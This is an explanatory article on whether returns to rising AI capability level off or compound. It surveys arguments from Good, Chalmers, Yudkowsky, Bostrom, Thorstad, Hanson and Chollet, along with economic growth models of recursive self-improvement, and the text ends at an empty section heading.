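# Whether returns to increasing AI capability level off or keep compounding

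## What levelling off and compounding mean

Returns to AI capability are how much a further gain in capability adds to a given result, such as research progress or completed work. Researchers disagree about how these returns change as AI systems improve. They may level off, with each gain bringing less than the last, so that progress slows and perhaps stops. Or they may compound, with AI systems contributing so much to AI research that each improvement makes the next come sooner.

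The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for compounding in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind (quoted in Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use. He thought the first one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, according to the excerpts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He was wrong about the date, but his argument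 does not depend on it.

Good's premises support a first step, in which a machine better at design than any person could build a better machine than people do. They don't establish how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the new machine would improve on itself by an equal amount. Ord observes that the passage only implies the repetition, in which one AI system creates a second and the second creates a third. Many replies to Good start from that gap.

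Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ord uses the term for everything from projects in which people still do almost all the work to projects in which AI does all of it, including cases where the gains soon die out. Under this definition, recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also requires the acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Some growth models reserve the word "explosion"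 for growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, say they study recursive self-improvement because capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and they want to know whether to expect an acceleration. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly plateau, slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

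### Agents, compute and efficiency

Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. A coding agent, for example, reads a company's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

Compute is short for computational resources, meaning chips and the software and data centres that make them usable. AI developers use training compute to create a model by adjusting its numerical parameters on large amounts of data. They use inference compute to run the finished model, whether for customers or for their own research, and experimental compute to run trials that test whether new methods work. Tadepalli separates the three because a shortage of any one could hold back progress for a different reason. His own model covers only the inference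 compute that runs automated researchers, and he notes that it cannot show whether a lack of training or experimental compute would prevent an explosion. Inference compute can also raise capability directly, since an AI model often solves harder problems when it can work through intermediate steps.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a quarter of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. Tadepalli, however, uses "efficiency" to mean the research output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do. Algorithmic efficiency can rise without this second measure rising, because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it.

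### Four relations behind one word

"Returns" can refer to at least four relations, and a claim that returns are falling means little until its author says which.

One relation is between inputs and capability, or how much more capable a system becomes when its developer adds compute, data or research labour. Suppose a capability score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in training compute. Moving from 10 units of compute to 100 takes 90 more units, and the next point takes 900, so returns to compute fall steeply. But if developers multiply their compute by ten every two years, the score still rises by a steady half point a year, and a chart of scores against dates doesn't show that each point takes more compute than the last. The slowdown shows up on the chart only when compute grows more slowly.

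How much capability speeds up research is a separate question. A system that writes code twice as well does not double the pace of research if people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs among the frictions that limit the speed-up. Much recent improvement also comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that success on such tasks does not imply progress in the other skills research needs, such as choosing hypotheses or recognising that an approach has failed. This objection is reasonable but limited, because programming is itself checkable, as Salvaggio grants, and makes up a large part of AI research.

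Research progress must then turn back into capability, and at this step ideas may become harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Another reason adding researchers helps less than proportionally, which Chan and colleagues also mention, is that people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

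These last two relations, from capability to research and from research back to capability, form the loop in Good's argument. Roughly, the loop speeds up by itself only if each doubling of research effort yields improvements that more than double the effort available for the next round. Growth models give the exact condition.

Finally, more capable AI has effects outside AI research, in medicine, industry and ordinary work. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of an explosion seriously, accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators need to be satisfied. In their example, AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but someone would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

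Because these relations are separate, one can flatten while another keeps rising. AI research could accelerate for a year without any noticeable effect on hospitals. Capability could also stop improving while output in the wider economy kept growing for a decade, as firms learned to use the systems they already had.

### Diminishing returns without a plateau

Returns diminish when each equal addition to an input increases the result by less than the one before. A plateau is a level that the result approaches but does not pass. Diminishing returns do not imply a plateau, although people often infer one from them.

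Returns can diminish without levelling off. An invented laboratory whose yearly output equals the square root of its number of researchers produces 10 units with 100 researchers, 14.1 with 200 and 17.3 with 300. Each extra hundred adds less than the hundred before, but output has no ceiling. With 10,000 researchers the laboratory produces 100 units, and a large enough staff can reach any figure. A second laboratory with n researchers produces 20n/(n + 100) units a year, which is 10 units with 100 researchers, 13.3 with 200 and 15 with 300. With 10,000 it produces 19.8, and no number of researchers will bring it to 20. Returns diminish in both laboratories, but only the second has a plateau. A manager who had never employed more than 300 researchers could easily mistake one pattern for the other.

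Economists describe such relations by their elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. In the square-root laboratory, the elasticity of output with respect to researchers is 0.5 at every size, so one per cent more researchers produce about half a per cent more output. When elasticity stays constant at a value between zero and one, returns keep diminishing but output never reaches a plateau. In the second laboratory, the elasticity falls from 0.5 at 100 researchers to about 0.01 at 10,000.

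Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period, and exponential when it gains the same percentage. At 10% a year, a quantity doubles roughly every 7.3 years, however large it has become. An exponential curve gets steeper on an ordinary chart even though its growth rate is constant. In the literature on intelligence explosions, acceleration usually means that the growth rate rises, say from 10% to 11% to 12%. Tadepalli's definition also excludes temporary rises in the growth rate.

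### Three series of improvements

A simple calculation shows how much depends on how quickly gains shrink. Suppose an AI system starts with a capability of 1, on some scale where percentages make sense, and each generation builds the next. In the first series, each generation is 10% better than the last. In the second, the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on). In the third, the gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on).

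| Generations completed | 10% each time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 10% divided by generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 | 1.248 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 | 1.330 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.214 | 1.667 |
| 1,000 | about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 1.214 | 2.097 |

The halving gains stop near 1.21 because the percentages have a finite sum. The total of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20, and compounding raises the overall gain only slightly, to 21.4%. Dividing the first gain by the generation number instead gives percentages whose sum has no limit. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Capability therefore passes every level eventually, but very slowly. It doubles at about the 620th generation and reaches four times its starting value at about the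 637,000th. Ord makes the same point about sums, noting that if the nth round adds 1/n, the total grows without bound even though the additions shrink towards zero.

All three series compound, in that each gain multiplies what earlier gains have built. The second series also levels off, so levelling off and compounding are not strict opposites.

In the first two rows of the table, the system with a ceiling and the system without one have identical histories after two generations and differ by less than 4% after five. Real capability scores have measurement error, so a short record of them would not be enough to tell the two systems apart.

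For anyone preparing for increasingly capable AI systems, the height of a plateau matters more than whether there is one. Suppose gains start at 10% and each is 1% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%). This series has a ceiling at about 17,000 times the starting level. After ten generations it reaches 2.49 times the starting level, close to the 2.59 times that constant 10% growth would produce. Ord expects even the most explosive processes to reach a limit eventually. Growth that looks exponential, or faster, is often the lower part of an S-shaped curve, and a model that ignores the limit can still describe growth across an enormous range of capability before the limit has much effect.

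Generations can also vary in length. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. In the third series, capability grows by 10% in the first generation but only 1% in the tenth. If the first generation takes a year and the tenth takes a month, the annualized growth rate rises from 10% to 12.7%, even though each generation contributes less than the last.

### Why the evidence comes in several kinds

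No single body of evidence covers all four relations. Arguments from first principles, like Good's, can show that a feedback loop is possible, but they don't give rates. Growth models turn rates into trajectories, but their accuracy depends on their inputs. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of how fast efficiency improves, the most important input to his model, differ by a factor of ten. Formal measures of intelligence offer an exact scale, but the choice of scale can itself create a plateau. A score that cannot exceed 1 will flatten near 1 even if the system keeps achieving more.

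The record of past research is long, but that research was done almost entirely by people. Experiments with AI agents, alone or in teams, allow proper comparisons on tasks short enough to run and grade, which excludes most of the work in a research programme. AI companies have the most direct data on AI systems working in AI research, and they decide what outsiders see. Salvaggio reports that when METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Data from the wider economy and other sciences come closest to what most people care about, but they arrive late and don't separate the systems' capability from how quickly hospitals, factories and offices adopt them.

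## Arguments from first principles for and against an intelligence explosion

Good's argument does not show that a machine that surpasses its designers could build a successor that surpasses it by as much. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers debated this for decades with almost no data on AI systems doing research, so they drew on human evolution, the history of technology and the differences between brilliant and ordinary people.

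### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and "soon" as within decades. He adds the condition that no war, shortage of resources, decision not to continue or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

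The last premise describes the explosion. Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each building the next. The first is more intelligent than its human creators by some ratio, say 10%. If every machine can build a successor that is better by at least the same ratio, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

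Chalmers lists several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, successive gains may shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He also notes that any measure of intelligence on which the argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match the ordinary meaning of intelligence.

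A second version of the argument replaces general intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. Other abilities then grow to the extent that they are correlated with it. This version fits current AI better, since programming is one of its strengths, but it also allows programming ability to explode while other abilities lag behind.

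Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to produce breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who he thinks was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two sound objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, Turing worked when computing had barely begun and the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is poor evidence about what happens many generations later. Second, the example concerns skill at design, and many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems.

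Chalmers has never claimed to have proved the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he called it the key issue and regretted that none of 26 published commentaries had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, so there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because the pupils' brains limit what teaching can do. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion. To test the thesis directly, researchers could hold compute and human help fixed, let successive AI systems each improve the next, and see whether the percentage gains persist.

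### Cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated the same question as one about returns on investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what happens when a system uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more hardware for itself, then uses its improved thinking to do the same again. He called this cognitive reinvestment.

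Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. A reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to illustrate that a small change in the return can turn a process that fades into one that sustains itself.

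He describes three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", the return on cognitive work grows only as the logarithm of the work invested. Suppose an AI system invests 1,000 units of work and gets back the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908 units. If it then invests all 1,006.908 units, it gets back about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. In the middle case, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In the third case, k is well above 1 and each round is quick, because the system can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

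Yudkowsky expected the third case. He argues that people have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computing for centuries but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent. This argument assumes that software improvements would be large and fast enough for the system to advance a long way before it had to wait for experiments or equipment. Yudkowsky grants that building new instruments might slow the process. Data on how much AI improves when compute stays fixed, and on how much research time is spent waiting for experiments, would help test this assumption.

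### From human evolution to machine research

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high is the evolution of human intelligence. On the dates he uses, natural selection took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the difference in intelligence between the two species didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

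He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. When a mutation made brain tissue more efficient, natural selection could have shrunk the brain to save energy. It should have done so if additional thinking brought little benefit, but brains grew instead.

One objection is that fossil dates don't measure equal steps in ability. Selection may also have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later stage, so that more selection went into each step. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did, but answers with a result from population genetics. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation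 had shrunk greatly, the brain would almost have stopped evolving. But the formula is about fitness, and a mutation's fitness benefit can stay large while its gain in thinking shrinks. As Yudkowsky concedes, a slight gain in cleverness can bring a large gain in offspring if everyone prefers the cleverest mate.

The comparison of chimpanzees with humans is also weak because humans talk, write and live in far greater numbers, and their knowledge accumulates. If crossing the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate explains most of the gap between what chimpanzees and humans have achieved, the comparison doesn't show how much a better brain would add by itself. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed that threshold, since they can't copy a skill from one mind to another as AI systems might. That is possible, but the fossil record can't confirm it.

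Applying the evidence from evolution to machine research also requires assuming that intelligence is no harder for engineers to improve than it was for natural selection. This is plausible, because selection relies on chance mutations and cannot plan ahead. A larger problem is that early humans did not use their intelligence to redesign their brains. Natural selection made the improvements, and its method stayed much the same throughout. The fossils are therefore evidence about how capability responds to outside pressure, but not about how much a more intelligent designer speeds up the next design, which is the other half of the feedback loop.

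Yudkowsky infers that if steady evolutionary pressure improved the brain without slowing down, a designer that gets better as it goes should accelerate. This follows only if greater intelligence brings greater ability at design. That assumption is close to the proportionality thesis, so the argument from evolution can't independently support the thesis. The argument does count against the view that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve somewhere below the human level. Above that level, the relevant evidence is whether AI systems' progress slows as they pass the best humans at a skill.

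### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the question into two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The rate at which intelligence grows is the first divided by the second:

growth in intelligence per unit of time = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

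Suppose an AI system does its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives infinite intelligence in finite time. In Bostrom's version, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

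Bostrom bases his case for falling recalcitrance on computing. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each added unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort behind computer chips was far from constant, since keeping transistor counts doubling took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

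The growth in research effort weakens Bostrom's case less than it seems to, because it shows that each *doubling* of the transistor count took more effort, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added *unit*. A count that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so does the number of transistors added per year. The effort behind each added transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, even though total effort rose. Thorstad's reply succeeds only if, as he claims, every doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, in which case each unit of intelligence did take more effort. Whether recalcitrance rose or fell thus depends on whether progress is measured in transistors or in doublings, and the history of chips cannot determine which measure is right.

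Bostrom also suggests that recalcitrance could drop suddenly, for instance after the first computer emulation of a human brain or a single insight into software. Thorstad accepts that quick early gains are likely after a new invention, but he finds no argument that they would continue through the many rounds of improvement an explosion requires.

### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, because the growth they predict is so unusual. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Rapid growth also often comes to an end. A 1960 model projected an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

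His central argument is that research uses up the easy discoveries first and leaves the harder ones, much like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. He argues that cleverer researchers don't escape this problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

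Thorstad gives good evidence that AI research will become harder, but it doesn't follow that AI research will slow down. In his example of computer chips, each researcher achieved less over time, but progress continued because total research effort grew. AI systems that do research could increase that effort much faster than hiring did. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic needs the stronger premise that ideas become harder to find faster than AI adds research effort. Thorstad does not estimate either rate.

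He takes a separate argument, about bottlenecks, from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be mining, construction or energy supply. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The argument also depends on the slow part staying slow. Yudkowsky expects a capable system to put most of its effort into whatever is holding it back, or to find a way around it. AI companies can observe which tasks still take up researchers' time after AI has taken over the others.

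### Losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) applies similar doubts to present-day language models. He agrees that AI tools are transforming engineering and research jobs, and expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks an explosion depends on three assumptions: AI models keep improving themselves in a closed loop, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the loop runs without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three. He argues that loss and repetition increase as a developer applies more compute and agents to a problem, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

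One source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents can already run experiments on their own to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors on data it wasn't trained on. But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance.

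Lambert's three assumptions are stronger than an explosion requires. Exponential growth needs only constant percentage gains, not increasing ones. The loop can also have losses. The Chicago pile lost neutrons through its surface and to impurities, but it sustained its reaction because enough of them struck uranium. Lambert's conclusion holds only if losses grow with scale until they cancel the gains. He supports this with his experience of how developers train models, which is relevant but doesn't show how fast losses grow. It would help to measure how much more a laboratory achieves when it doubles its number of agents, and whether agents that raise a model's score on one measure also make the model better in general.

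### One system or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a single AI system would have little chance of outpacing everyone else by working on itself, because innovation consists mostly of many small improvements that people and firms make across an economy, each relying on the others. He and Yudkowsky debated this at length in late 2008. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, which he warns Hanson had not confirmed, no single agent contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that at first.

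Hanson argues against a sudden explosion inside one project, but his argument is compatible with rapid compounding across many. He doesn't predict that growth will level off, and has estimated that an economy with machine intelligence could double in between a month and a year, far faster than any economy has grown.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI project could pull away from its rivals if they were unable to copy its improvements. Early humans left chimpanzees behind because no human gene could cross into the chimpanzee population, whereas the country with the most advanced technology doesn't leave all others behind, because its knowledge crosses borders. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds the condition that self-improvement must be the fastest route to progress, not just a fast one. If Hanson is right, competitors should keep matching the leading developer's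 advances even as AI does more of that developer's research. A steadily growing lead would favour Yudkowsky's view.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that no brain or program has intelligence by itself. "Intelligence is situational", he wrote in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Florent Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In Chollet's view, a brain works together with a body, other people and a culture, and much of human ability resides in civilization rather than in the brain. He concluded that the current limit on our intelligence is our environment. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

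Chollet also treats science as an existing self-improving system. Its discoveries provide tools for further discoveries, and the effort devoted to it has grown exponentially, but he finds that its progress has been linear. He expects intelligence to advance at the same linear pace (reported in Mind Matters, 2018). Even if he is right about science, his conclusion requires the further premise that AI will not make research effort grow faster. For example, if science takes one step forward each time research effort doubles, and AI halves the doubling time, science will advance twice as fast.

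Part of his essay relied on the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result about search methods. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem applies only to random problems, on which nothing beats brute-force search. The problems that researchers work on have structure, which an intelligent system can exploit.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's mockery of the belief that intelligence gives its holders almost supernatural powers. He called this a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and added that the civilization of 2017 could seem magical to people from 1517. The second example supports Chollet at least as well, because human brains hardly changed in those five centuries, so accumulated knowledge and tools must account for nearly all of the difference. *The intelligence explosion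 revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. An AI system could still increase techne by building better tools, so the feedback loop remains, with part of it outside the system's own mind.

In March 2026 Chollet went further and described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. He grants that machines will be faster and have more memory, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but considers Chollet's post mostly wrong.

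Chollet's conclusion requires both that such a ratio has a maximum, which is easy to accept, and that people, with their tools, are already close to it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit. Research output also depends on how fast a system works and how many copies of it there are. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Asia Times*, stresses that data centres can multiply machine intelligence in a way nobody can multiply people, and that AI can find patterns in masses of data too large for people to hold in mind or explain to one another.

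The evidence on whether returns level off probably differs by subject. An AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, so human mathematics was not near its limit. Election forecasting may have less room for improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at it than trained people, because chance causes errors that no forecaster can avoid. AI research resembles both subjects, since proofs and programs have checkable answers but the results of large experiments are hard to foresee.

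### What very clever people can tell us

A related argument starts from differences in intelligence among people. Smith remarks that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" when discussing where to have lunch. If so much extra intelligence makes so little difference to most of what people do, even more of it in a machine might make little difference too.

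Extrapolating from clever people's modest advantage to intelligence beyond the human range has two problems. First, people differ much less in their biology than machines could differ from one another. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the average size. Returns that are flat within such a narrow range may or may not stay flat above it. Second, clever people share everyone else's constraints. They cannot copy themselves, redesign their brains or work around the clock, and they wait as long as their colleagues for an experiment to finish. Their advantage may be modest more because of these constraints than because extra intelligence is of little use.

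The choice of which result to measure also matters. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person, and the feedback loop depends on research output. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against more than fifty thousand people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Together they played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won, so at least in chess, greater numbers did not fully make up for a difference in ability.

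Examples like von Neumann can make intelligence seem more productive than it is, because people remember him for what he achieved and forget equally clever people who achieved little. The ordinary lives of many very intelligent people support Thorstad's point that greater intelligence does not always bring a greater ability to design things, which weakens the proportionality thesis. But they are not evidence of a ceiling just above the human range. To test for such a ceiling, researchers would have to give AI systems of increasing capability the same compute, tools and time, and see whether their research output keeps rising after they pass the best human researchers.

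## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Good's claim that better machines would do better research and Thorstad's claim that ideas become harder to find can both be true. Growth models put both effects into one equation, and whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Most of these models adapt an economist's equation for human research.

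### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Many growth models of the early 1990s predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the record of industrialized economies did not fit this prediction, and changed the model so that it did. Researchers who study AI now write his equation as

rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

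where ^ marks a power. A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its rate of improvement.

The exponent β (beta) represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β were zero, a fixed staff would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, the percentage shrinks. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows how fast:

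growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

With β at 0.5 and a fixed staff, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. Returns diminish, but A never levels off, and over long periods it grows roughly with the square of time. The equation can't produce a plateau at any positive value of β, so a good fit to past data isn't evidence against a ceiling. Ord regards the missing ceiling as a by-product of the equation's simple form.

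Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing. Each 1% added to research effort R raises the growth rate of efficiency A by about λ per cent, and each 1% added to A lowers it by about β per cent. The two effects cancel when A grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 0.8 and effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 8% a year. Estimating the ratio requires only these two growth rates, not separate values of λ and β. Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, since a growing population can supply more and more researchers.

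### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort is proportional to A. Decades ago, Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec modelled how AI labour could speed up the improvement of computer chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organization Forethought applies the idea to software and asks whether better software could sustain an intelligence explosion while hardware stays the same.

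Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, every improvement lowers the growth rate and progress fades. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the acceleration sustains itself.

If λ is 0.5, a return to research of 0.8 requires a β of 0.625, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 8.3% (a factor of 2^(−0.125)). With the same λ, a return of 1.2 requires a β of about 0.417, and each doubling raises the growth rate by 5.9% (a factor of 2^0.083). The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

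| Return to research (λ/β) | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −8.3% | 15.2 years | 51.5 years |
| 1.0 | none | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | +5.9% | 7.8 years | 12.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold. The rows diverge slowly at first. The first three doublings take 3.3 years with a return of 0.8 and 2.8 years with a return of 1.2, so a return above one doesn't imply a sudden take-off. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference λ−β determines how sharply. If λ were 0.25 and the ratio still 1.2, each doubling would raise the growth rate by only 2.9%.

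In this model, the number of automated researchers grows but their ability doesn't, so Ord thinks "labour explosion" describes the result more precisely than "intelligence explosion". He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use research to make the systems more intelligent. But treating it as a lower bound assumes that AI can do every research task from the start. If it can't, extra copies of the same system don't help with the tasks it can't do.

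### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

AI systems don't yet do all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that covers any mixture of human and AI work. The paper draws each model as a diagram with arrows from inputs to results, where the strength of an arrow is the elasticity of the result with respect to the input. Multiplying the elasticities along a feedback loop gives the loop's strength, and the condition is that the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one. A 1% rise in A then increases the rate of improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate keeps rising.

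Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, efficiency directly affects further improvements in efficiency, with a strength of 1−β in Jones's equation. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, efficiency affects AI capability, which in turn affects improvements in efficiency. Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. If 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by only 0.2%, the total is 0.9 and progress fades.

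When AI does all the research, the two loops have strengths of 1−β and λ, and their sum exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β. The loop condition therefore agrees with the simpler model, and it also shows what changes when people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product:

return to research × percentage rise in research effort from 1% more efficiency > 1

If people and experiments still supply most of the research effort, a 1% gain in efficiency may raise total research effort by only 0.3%. The return to research must then exceed 3.3 for progress to accelerate. As AI takes over more of the work, the required return falls towards one. It could fall below one if each improvement made automated researchers better as well as more numerous.

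The elasticities can also change. If they total more than one, progress is accelerating now, but a shortage of some input could later lower one of them.

The core loop needs only capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without broad capabilities doing the same, for instance if practical skills depended on data that better algorithms couldn't replace. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, which fits the recent progress on tasks that computers can check.

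### The loop through revenue and compute

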